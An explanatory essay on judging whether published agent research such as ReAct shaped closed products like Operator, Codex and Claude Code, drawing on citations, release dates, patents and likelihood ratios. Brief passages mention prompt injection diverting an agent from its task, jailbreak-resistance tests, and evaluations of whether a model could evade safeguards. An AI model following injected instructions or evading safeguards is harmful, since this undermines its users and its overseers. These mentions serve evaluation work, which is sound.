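# Evidence for the influence of published research on closed AI agent products

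## What tracing an idea into a product would have to show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Several companies began selling capable agents in early 2025. By then, university groups and company laboratories had been publishing methods for building agents for some years, and a number of the products look much like what the papers describe. It is harder to establish how much the papers influenced the products, because the companies disclose little about how they built them. Citations, dates, job moves, interviews, source code and experiments can all help to connect a publication with a product. Most of this evidence helps to show whether a company used an idea, but much less of it helps to show whether the idea's publication made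 the product arrive sooner.

### Agents, models and harnesses

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out each one, while in an agent the model directs the sequence and the use of tools. The guide describes most agents as just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". To decide which products counted as agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required, among other things, write access to a computer and the ability to make at least three tool calls reliably without help.

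An agent has two parts, the model and the harness. The model is the trained neural network, which takes in text or images and produces text. The harness, sometimes called the scaffold, is the software around the model. It offers the model tools, carries out its actions, manages the text it receives at each step and blocks whatever the user has not permitted. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". A harness can be as small as roughly 100 lines of code, as in Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven. The commands and feedback the model works through make up its agent-computer interface, a term from *SWE-agent* (2024), a coding agent from Princeton.

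A published idea can enter a product through the harness or the model. Someone who reads the harness code may find an idea that the company wrote into it, but an outsider has no code to read if the company trained the idea into the model.

Four products supply most of the cases. Claude Code works in a programmer's terminal, where it searches code, edits files and runs tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced it in February 2025. Codex is OpenAI's family of coding agents, which share one harness. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the harness in detail. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and merged into ChatGPT that July, was an agent that clicked, scrolled and typed in its own web browser. Deep Research searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*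 (2025), it learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

All four are closed frontier agent products, meaning commercial agents built on a leading company's own model, where the model's training and much of the product's design are not public. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 23 were fully closed, while the developers of the other seven had published a framework or harness. Codex is one of the seven and Claude Code is not, but the training of the models inside the Codex harness is still not public. Asking the companies also yields little. Staufer and colleagues invited every developer to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

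### The agent loop

Every harness is built around an agent loop, in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The best-known published version is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Language models could already write out a chain of reasoning before answering a question, but they couldn't look anything up partway through. Other systems had models issue actions, mostly without written reasoning in between. *ReAct* combined reasoning and acting, so that the model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation, and starts again.

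Suppose that a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small calendar program. The loop might run as follows.

| Round | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out which test fails | Run the tests | One failure: the program treats 1900 as a leap year |
| 2 | Century years need a special rule, which the code may lack | Open the file with the leap-year function | The function checks only for divisibility by 4 |
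| 3 | Add the exception for centuries not divisible by 400 | Edit the function | The file has changed |
| 4 | Check the repair | Run the tests again | All tests pass |

After the fourth round the model writes a final message to the programmer instead of another action, and the loop stops. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests".

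Let $c_t$ be the context the model sees at step $t$, made up of the earlier observations and actions and the latest observation. An ordinary agent picks its next move from a set $A$ of actions that affect the outside world. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so that writing a sentence also counts as a move. An action from $A$ affects the environment and brings back an observation, whereas a thought from $L$ only adds its own text to the context. The new context is $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$, and the model's next choice depends on this longer text. In the calendar example, the sentence about century years doesn't change the program, but it makes the right edit more likely.

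To test whether the thoughts helped, Yao and colleagues deleted them from the worked examples in the prompt and ran the same model again. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games and the best without them in 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 40% and 30%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, adding thoughts raised the score only from 25.7% to 27.4%, while written reasoning without actions scored 29.4%. Yao and Cao (2022), in a Google Research post also titled *ReAct*, describe another check in which a person rewrote two mistaken thoughts in a failed ALFWorld game and the agent then completed the task.

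The Codex harness follows the same plan. In Bolin's account, the harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either returns a final message or requests a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's reasoning also goes into the next prompt, just as a ReAct thought stays in the context, though Bolin does not mention ReAct.

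### Four claims about a paper and a product

People who credit a product to a paper can be making claims of very different strength. ReAct and Operator make a good test case because a fair amount of information about both is public.

The weakest claim is *resemblance*, which means that the product does something the publication described. ReAct and Operator plainly resemble each other. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which presents the model behind Operator, describes a loop of perception, reasoning and action. The model observes screenshots, acts through clicks and keystrokes, and in between produces an "inner monologue" that tracks its progress. But two systems can be alike even if the builders of one had never heard of the other. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came out ten months before ReAct, so its team could not have read that paper. It presented an OpenAI model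 that answered questions by repeatedly issuing browser commands (search, click on a link, scroll, quote a passage) and reading the page that came back. How similar WebGPT and ReAct seem depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Both are models that act, see the result and act again, but WebGPT had no separate written thoughts and started each step with a fresh context that kept only a summary of the earlier steps.

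*Exposure* is the claim that the people who built the product knew of the publication. For Operator this is certain, because the credits in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) include Shunyu Yao, the first author of ReAct. But people may know a method and not use it. The same credits list Reiichiro Nakano, the first author of *WebGPT*, as a research lead, so the team also had an older loop of OpenAI's own to start from. OpenAI also trained Operator's model with reinforcement learning, which can favour reasoning between actions even if nobody on the team has a particular paper in mind. The company credits "years of foundational research" without naming any of it.

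*Use* means that the builders drew on the publication when they made the product. Use sometimes leaves evidence that is hard to explain otherwise. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted, word for word, the vocabulary of Claude Code's hooks, the points at which a user's own scripts can step in. Independent discovery seldom produces identical names. No evidence this strong connects Operator with ReAct. Even if Operator's builders took the idea of written thoughts from the paper, the product might have come out on the same day without it. They could have found the idea in earlier work on written reasoning, or in Inner Monologue, a robot-planning system that Yao and colleagues name as perhaps their closest forerunner. They might also have discovered it themselves in a week of experiments, while the launch waited for a model that could read a screen reliably.

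The borrowed part may also have contributed less than its reputation suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that success in tasks such as ALFWorld came mainly from the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task itself, rather than from alternating thoughts with actions. This is evidence against ReAct as a prompting method, but it is little evidence about a model trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks, as Operator's was.

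The fourth claim, *acceleration*, is that the company deployed the capability earlier than it would have without the publication. This is usually the hardest to support, though it does not require the company to have used the paper. A paper might lead a rival to launch an agent, and that launch might push the company to release its own sooner, even if its engineers had ignored the paper.

### The date that nobody observes

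Acceleration is a difference between two dates:

acceleration = deployment date without the publication − actual deployment date

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. If it would have done so on 23 March 2025 without the ReAct paper, the paper accelerated the release by 59 days. If the date would have been the same, the acceleration was zero. It can be negative if a paper led the builders to spend time on an approach that failed. The actual date is on OpenAI's website, but the date without the paper is hypothetical, so no archive or leaked memo contains it. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with a single patient, who either takes the drug or does not, and they get around it by comparing large groups. There is only one Operator release, so no such comparison is possible.

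"Without the publication" describes a world in which the paper did not appear but the idea still existed. Yao worked on ReAct as an intern at Google, with co-authors on the Google Brain team, so Google would have had the method anyway. OpenAI would have had to rediscover it, find it in someone else's paper, or hire a person who knew it, as it eventually did. The same paper can therefore accelerate development by different amounts at different companies.

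Researchers who have found a better way to build agents, and who worry about how fast deployed capability is advancing, need an estimate of this acceleration before they publish. So do funders and officials who debate how open such research should be. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defends such sharing. One commenter on the post argued that the main question is "counterfactuality", because things people would have done anyway call for quite different considerations from things they would not, but conceded that nobody knows in advance which are which. Learning afterwards that a company used the method would not provide the estimate, because publication could have sped up the company's product by two years or not at all.

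### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

Evidence about closed products is nearly always indirect, and the strength of each piece depends on how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards.

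In an invented example, a company that used a certain paper would cite it 30% of the time, and a company that did not use it would cite it 10% of the time, perhaps as background reading. A citation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, so it multiplies the odds that the company used the paper by 3. The two kinds of company would leave the paper out 70% and 90% of the time, so the absence of a citation multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78.

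If 100 of 200 companies used a paper, and 30 of those users and 10 of the non-users cite it, then a company that cites the paper has a 75% chance (30 in 40) of having used it. Of the 160 companies that do not cite it, 70 still used it, or about 44%. A citation therefore raises the probability of use from 50% to 75%, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 44%. When companies rarely cite papers, a missing citation is weak evidence that they did not use one.

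Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, and often they are not. A company that has hired a paper's author may well cite the paper for that reason, so counting the hire and the citation as independent evidence would make someone too confident.

The same invented companies show why evidence that a company used the paper is only weak evidence that the paper accelerated its work. Suppose that half of the users launched earlier because of the paper, that no other company did, and that the users who gained time cite the paper as often as those who did not. Among users, a citation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.30 = 1 for acceleration, so it does not help distinguish those who gained time from those who did not. Before any evidence, the chance that a given company gained time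 is 25%. A citation raises this to 37.5%, only because it makes it more likely that the company used the paper. A signed statement from the engineers that they had worked from the paper would raise it to 50%, and further proof of use could not raise it any higher. That would take evidence about what the company would otherwise have done and how long that would have taken.

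## Citations in technical reports, system cards and patents

Companies publish few documents about their closed agents in which they could cite research. The main one is the system card, which accompanies a model or product and deals mostly with tests and safeguards. In the cards examined here, OpenAI and Anthropic name the tests they ran much more often than the research behind an agent's design. The absence of a design paper from a system card is therefore almost no evidence that the builders didn't use it.

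### What OpenAI cited for Operator

The reference list in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) has seven entries, none of which is a paper about how to build an agent. Five are OpenAI's own documents: the system card for GPT-4o (the model from which the company trained Operator), a blog post about Operator's model, a framework for grading dangerous capabilities, the usage policies and the developer documentation. The other two are papers that introduced tests. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), and OSWorld measures how well an agent carries out tasks on a real computer.

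The list was probably even shorter at launch. OpenAI refers to OSWorld and the developer documentation only in a section it added on 11 March 2025, when it opened the model to outside developers. Without that section, StrongREJECT is the only outside work on the list.

A citation like the one to StrongREJECT is conclusive evidence that OpenAI used the paper, but only to measure Operator. OpenAI took both the test and a scoring rule from it. The rule rates a model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, and Operator scored 0.66 to GPT-4o's 0.37. OpenAI had to identify the test because readers couldn't interpret those scores without knowing it. A benchmark can also shape a product during development by giving the developers a score to raise, but OpenAI does not discuss whether OSWorld did that for Operator.

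The same card contains several clear cases of use without citation. In one test, OpenAI asked Operator to run AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. In others, it asked for the language model Mistral 7B or for text from NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. None of the three is in the reference list. The card also discusses prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions that divert the agent from its task, but cites no research on it. The training data included material from unnamed "industry-standard machine learning datasets". People outside OpenAI built and published at least some of those datasets, so OpenAI in effect acknowledges relying on published work that it does not credit.

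The few sentences on training are more informative than the reference list. OpenAI used supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct behaviour, to teach Operator to read the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. Some of the examples came from people who demonstrated tasks on a computer. Reinforcement learning then added "reasoning, error correction, and the ability to adapt to unexpected events". In ReAct, the reasoning between actions came mainly from worked examples in a prompt. This difference makes it less likely that OpenAI followed the paper's procedure, though the company could still have taken from it the idea that an agent should reason between actions.

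OpenAI thanks Shunyu Yao, first author on the ReAct paper, and Reiichiro Nakano, first author on the WebGPT paper, for contributing to the system card. The card omits both papers, even though they are these contributors' best-known work, so its omissions are weak evidence of what the company's engineers had read.

### Two system cards from September 2026

System cards were much longer by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages. Its table of contents includes no reference list, and links in the opening pages lead to Anthropic's own policies, reports and products.

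The capabilities chapter has headings for more than two dozen benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OSWorld 2.0. Other sections name safety evaluations such as SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic lists among its tests of whether the model could evade safeguards. Anthropic describes training in about a page. It trained the model on a mixture of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". That description would fit almost any recent language model, and it includes no specific technique for improving agents. The only heading that mentions harnesses is in the capabilities chapter.

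OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has numbered citations. The first is to OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated attacker used to test the company's models and train them to resist attacks. In the section on data and training, which is three short paragraphs long, OpenAI attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning and names no paper or outside method. In the section on prompt injection, however, it names Gray Swan, an outside company with which it ran some of the tests. Anthropic also reports a result on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

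OpenAI sometimes explains where an agent came from, and when it does, it refers to its own products. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent as a combination of Deep Research and Operator, with an added terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. In late September 2026, the company added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", a line of always-on agents, and described them as built on "existing model and agent capabilities". These accounts may well be accurate, but Operator's list of seven references includes no design paper, so readers cannot use it to trace ChatGPT agent's design any further back.

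### Why companies name tests but not methods

All three main system cards refer to published tests more than published methods. The sample is small, and only the Operator card has a complete count, with two test papers cited and no design papers. Naming a benchmark in a heading is also not quite the same as citing the paper that introduced it. Still, one would expect this pattern given the purpose of a system card.

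OpenAI describes the Operator system card as an outline of "safety work carried out prior to releasing Operator". To judge that work, readers need to know which tests the company ran and how the product scored. Public benchmarks also let readers compare companies. Anthropic takes most of its figures for other developers' models from those developers' published results or from public leaderboards, which it could not do if companies did not name their tests. Naming the source of a design would not help readers interpret the scores, and it might help a competitor.

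The people who assemble a system card may not know where an idea in the product came from. OpenAI credits Legal, Communications and Product Marketing for the Operator card, along with Research and several other teams. An engineer could have taken an idea from a paper two years earlier without mentioning it to whoever compiled the references.

Likelihood ratios show how much the weight of a missing citation depends on the type of document. Suppose that 2% of companies that used a design paper would cite it in a system card, and that 1% of companies that had not used it would do so. A missing citation then multiplies the odds of use by 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99, which barely changes them. Now suppose that the same companies wrote academic papers about their agents, where reviewers expect a discussion of earlier designs. If 80% of the companies that used the design paper and 20% of the others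 would cite it there, a missing citation multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. All four percentages are invented, but a missing citation is surely weaker evidence in a system card than in an academic paper.

With these rates, a citation in a system card would only double the odds that the product used the paper, though a sentence such as "we adapted our interface from this paper" would leave little doubt. Counting citations across many cards would also be misleading, because it would rank benchmarks at the top and agent designs near the bottom, even if the designs had contributed far more to the products.

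### How much developers disclose

Many agents come with much less documentation than Operator did. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 agents, from prices and release dates to architecture and safety testing. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) were empty. Only four agents had safety evaluations of both the agent itself and the model inside it.

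Even completed fields average only 14 words, which is enough to name a model or list some tools but not to explain how developers arrived at a design. Staufer and colleagues worked from public material and correspondence with developers, and did not experiment on the agents, so the Index mostly records what developers chose to disclose.

They also found that nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This also makes it harder to trace ideas through citations. If OpenAI trained a published method into a GPT model, the method would influence every agent built on that model. The companies selling those agents would have no reason to cite the paper and might never have heard of it.

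Companies have also become more secretive. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, technology companies spent a decade attracting academics by promising they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, the leading AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports on a study that found the industry withholding key information.

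Conference papers also show some sign that companies are publishing less. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that the share of papers at ten leading AI conferences that acknowledge company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They do not conclude that companies were doing less research, because some of it may have moved to other outlets. They note that OpenAI mostly publishes through its own channels. When a company publishes less, its failure to cite a particular work is weaker evidence about that work's influence.

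### Citations between universities and companies

Research papers do contain full reference lists, and there are enough of them for statistics. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, studied papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. They extracted the methods, tools, datasets and measures of performance that the papers mention, and compared university research with company research. One of their tools was cosine similarity, which can be written as

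$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

In a simplified version, $a$ and $b$ list how often each side mentions each method. If universities mention two methods 3 and 4 times, and companies mention them 4 and 3 times, the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the same result, so the measure can show that two groups work on similar things, but not which group learned from the other or whether both learned from a third.

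Zhao and colleagues found that the two sides grew more alike, particularly after changes in technology. They used citations to study the direction of influence, and found that academia became less dominant during such changes and the exchange became more balanced. This step assumes, as research on citations commonly does, that a citation represents knowledge passing from the cited work to the citing one. The assumption comes partly from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that scientists are expected to acknowledge the work they build on. A team shipping a product is not bound by that norm, however strong it is among scientists.

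Industry may also cite differently from universities. In a set of nearly 50,000 conference papers, Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded research increasingly cites other industry-funded research and favours recent work. If people inside AI companies cite in the same way, a missing citation to a university paper such as *SWE-agent* would be even weaker evidence of no influence than a missing citation to a rival company's paper. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the study classifies papers by funding, so a university group with a company grant counts as industry-funded even if none of its members has ever worked on a product.

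Both datasets end in 2022, the year ReAct appeared, so they cover very little of the research on language-model agents and none of the products in question. Newer data would still have a more basic limitation, because a company's papers come from the employees it allows to publish, on the subjects it allows them to discuss, and other people may have built the product. If an OpenAI researcher cited ReAct in a paper about evaluation, this would show only that one employee had come across it, which nobody would have doubted given how famous ReAct is. A company paper is good evidence about a product when it describes the system the company sells, and such papers are scarce for closed agents.

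### What a citation says about influence

Even in academic work, authors often cite papers that hardly influenced them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about a random sample of 17,154 of their references. The respondents said that 54% of the references had influenced them only slightly or not at all.

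A citation can still be good evidence of influence, depending on how likely that influence seemed without it. If 46% of cited papers had more than a minor influence, the odds that a cited paper did are 0.46 / 0.54, or about 0.85. Suppose that only 5% of all the papers an author might have cited had that much influence. The odds before seeing the citation were then 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, so the citation multiplied them by about 16. If the starting figure was 30%, the citation only doubled them. A citation to an obscure paper can therefore be stronger evidence of influence than a citation to a paper that everyone in the field has absorbed.

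Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that references to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence. Part of this difference may exist because famous papers probably influence more people, whether or not those people cite them. The finding may therefore overstate how much a citation adds to the evidence for the influence of ReAct, which researchers have cited thousands of times.

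The survey started from references that authors had made, so it does not measure how often people leave out work that influenced them, which is the more common problem with closed products. The respondents were also academics describing their own papers, not employees preparing a company's safety document.

### Patents on agent methods

Patents look more promising because a company has to describe an invention in some detail to obtain one, but the papers cited in a patent did not necessarily influence the invention. The citations identify earlier work against which the patent office judges whether the invention is new. In the United States, applicants must disclose relevant earlier work they know about, and an examiner then searches for more. Lawyers have reason to list anything that might matter, and the examiner may add a paper the inventor has never seen.

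Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, tested how far patent citations correspond to a real flow of knowledge. They surveyed inventors who had received patents in 1993, asking each about two patents that the inventor's own patent cited and a third, the "placebo", that covered similar technology but was not cited. They needed the placebo because people who work on similar problems often know of one another's work anyway. The inventors reported significantly more communication with the inventors of the cited patents than with those of the placebos, so the citations carried information. But about half of the citations corresponded to no communication that the inventors could perceive.

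In a patent on an agent method, a citation to ReAct would be stronger evidence of influence if it came from the applicant rather than the examiner. Granted US patents mark which citations came from the examiner. Even a citation from the applicant may only mean that a lawyer ran a thorough search.

Patents also appear late, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. If OpenAI had applied for a patent on part of Operator on its release date, 23 January 2025, the application would have become public around late July 2026. American law lets inventors file up to a year after they disclose their own invention, so OpenAI could have filed for something disclosed in that release as late as January 2026, with publication in July 2027. A company that seeks protection only in the United States can ask the office not to publish the application unless it grants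 the patent. Companies can also keep a method secret and file nothing.

A patent's filing date may be more useful than its citations. If a company had applied for a patent on alternating written reasoning with actions before ReAct appeared in October 2022, it would have had the idea without the paper. A later application could reflect either borrowing or independent discovery. Even an earlier application would not prove that the method went into a product, since companies patent many things they never sell.

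## Publication dates and product release dates

Dates can rule out a paper's influence on a product, which citations almost never do. If a company finished a product before anyone outside the paper's team could have known the paper's contents, the company did not use the paper. Dates are much weaker evidence for influence, because a product released after a paper may draw on the paper, on an older source that both used, or on nothing outside the company.

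A product that used a paper must have come out after its builders learned of the idea. Suppose that half of the products that did not use the paper also came out after it. Finding that the paper came first then multiplies the odds that a product used it by 1 / 0.5 = 2. For a paper from 2022 and an agent from 2025, the multiplier is close to 1, because practically every capable agent came out after 2022, whether or not its builders had read the paper.

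Let $a$ be the first day the builders could have learned of the idea from the paper's authors, and $d$ the last day they could have put it into the product. They could have used the idea from the paper only if $a \le d$. Outsiders usually can't see either date. They see the publication date $p$, which may be much later than $a$, and the release date $r$, which may be much later than $d$. The builders may have used a draft of a paper published after the release ($p > r$), and even a paper published before the release ($p < r$) may have come too late to use. Most agents also change after release, so $d$ differs between versions.

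### From ReAct to the agents of 2025

| Date | Event | Full months from ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | OpenAI publishes WebGPT | 9 before |
| 6 October 2022 | The ReAct preprint appears | 0 |
| 17 March 2023 | Developers are using ReAct through LangChain | 5 after |
| 13 June 2023 | OpenAI adds function calling to its programming interface | 8 after |
| 30 May 2024 | Anthropic makes tool use generally available | 19 after |
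| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases a test version of computer use | 24 after |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator | 27 after |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI releases Deep Research | 27 after |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code | 28 after |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the first Codex agent for the terminal | 30 after |

Every system in this table except WebGPT came out late enough to have drawn on the ReAct paper.

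By March 2023, ReAct had spread beyond research. In *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, Willison (2023) relayed developer Matt Webb's account of ReAct and LangChain, a programming library that connects models to tools. Webb also pointed out that the price of using ChatGPT's model had just fallen by 90%, which made it far cheaper to call a model many times in a loop. The ReAct paper had come out five months earlier, so it may have prompted this wave of agent building, but the price cut would explain the timing just as well.

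With function calling, a developer describes the available functions, and the model replies with the name of one and its inputs in a fixed format. The developer's program runs the function and returns the result. In the eight months between the ReAct paper and the release of function calling, OpenAI could have read the paper and trained a model with it in mind. It could also have got the idea from WebGPT's browser commands, or from watching developers struggle to extract tool requests from ordinary text. Unlike WebGPT, ReAct has the model write a thought before each action, and function calling does not require this step.

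Anthropic released computer use, which let Claude operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, three months before OpenAI released Operator, which did something similar in its own browser. Three months is a short time to collect human demonstrations, train a model on them and add reinforcement learning. So OpenAI had probably settled Operator's basic design before Anthropic's release, though the company could still have changed Operator's launch date in response.

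The 27 to 30 months between ReAct and the products of 2025 do not rule out any explanation. By then, an engineer could have learned the agent loop from the paper, from LangChain or from either company's developer documentation. A longer interval gives people more time both to read a paper and to learn the same idea elsewhere.

The dates also do not rule out an influence on how companies trained their agents. In November 2022, Yao and colleagues described using the largest version of Google's PaLM model to generate ReAct-style runs, keeping the successful ones and training smaller versions of PaLM on them. They also planned to combine ReAct with strong reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The general idea of training agents this way was therefore public 26 months before Operator's release, although the reinforcement learning part was only a one-sentence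 plan, not a working method.

### Drafts, conference papers and embargoes

A paper's conference or journal date may be many months after its first release. ReAct appeared at a machine-learning conference in May 2023, two months after Willison's note on its use by developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a preprint about its R1 model in January 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company added technical details in response to the referees and revealed the cost of training R1 for the first time. A rival could have read about the method in January, but not the added details or the training cost.

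Researchers' colleagues often know of an idea before the preprint appears. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues thank Google's Brain team and Princeton's language-processing group for feedback and for help deciding the project's scope. People in both groups therefore knew something about ReAct while the work was under way, including people at Google, which later sold agents.

Companies also hold papers back on purpose. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff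 members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which introduced the type of neural network behind today's language models.

Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. Nolan (2026) returned to the policy 16 months later in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* and reported no relaxation of it.

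An embargo can make a product appear to predate the research behind it. Suppose that researchers at a company finish a method in January, a product team there releases a feature based on it in April, and the paper appears in July. An outsider comparing the dates would wrongly conclude that the feature could not have come from the research. For another company, which has no access to the draft, July is the relevant date, unless someone who knows the method takes a job there before then and shares it.

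The start of work on a product is usually even harder to date than the start of work on a paper. The date sometimes appears in interviews, as it does for Deep Research, but seldom in release announcements.

### Chance matches

Anyone who starts with a product and looks for earlier papers that may have influenced it has hundreds to choose from. Suppose 200 papers came out before a product, none of them influenced it, and each has a 2% chance of resembling one of its features by coincidence. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%, and the average number of matches is four. Even with 35 papers, a match would be slightly more likely than not.

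Many papers on agents are variations on one another, so their matches are not independent. If the 200 papers fell into 20 groups of ten, and the papers in each group all matched or all failed to match, the chance of any match would be $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. But a searcher who found a match would find at least ten similar papers at once, which could easily look like overwhelming evidence.

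Now suppose that one of the 200 papers really was the source and is certain to match. The other 199 would still produce about four coincidental matches on average. A searcher who picked one of the matching papers at random would have only about a one in four chance of picking the source. (The chance is a little better than one in five because the number of coincidental matches varies and is sometimes well below four.)

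A searcher can avoid much of this problem by choosing one paper before examining the product, since the chance of a coincidental match is then only 2%. Comparing details also helps, because if each paper has a 0.01% chance of a detailed match by coincidence, the chance of finding one among the 200 is about 2%. The hook names that Codex shares with Claude Code are detailed enough to be convincing, but a loop in which a model reasons, acts and observes is too general.

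### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. R1 could not use tools at release, so it was not an agent. The two models are still relevant here because Operator and Deep Research also depend on reinforcement learning, and because the public record on o1 and R1 is unusually full.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) disclosed that the company had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Scores rose with more training and more time spent on each answer. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.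 It listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning.

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. It released the full model, with a paper on its training, on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained without worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek had it write 16 answers to each question and rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work.

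The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

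OpenAI is very unlikely to have learned the basic idea behind o1 from DeepSeek, although the publication and release dates alone would allow it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. But *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, places the first convincing results in mid-2023, in a research project called "RLSlow". OpenAI therefore had the basic idea working well before the GRPO paper and more than a year before it released o1, so the paper could at most have influenced later refinements.

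Pachocki wrote three years after the event and has an interest in OpenAI having been first. But in November 2023, before the GRPO paper, the press reported on a secret OpenAI project, Q*, that involved mathematical reasoning. These reports support an early date.

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. In January 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that led to o1. The blogger thezvi reproduced the statement in *DeepSeek*. Chen knew how o1 worked, so his statement is good evidence that the two methods overlapped, which outsiders could not check. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek worked independently, because Chen was relying on DeepSeek's paper, which describes what the researchers did but not everything they had read or heard.

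The GRPO paper supports Chen's claim about the algorithm. Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, who created R1-Zero, all co-wrote the February 2024 paper. But its results were modest. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, and the model had already trained on step-by-step reasoning. These results gave little reason to expect that a much larger effort would produce long, self-correcting chains of thought.

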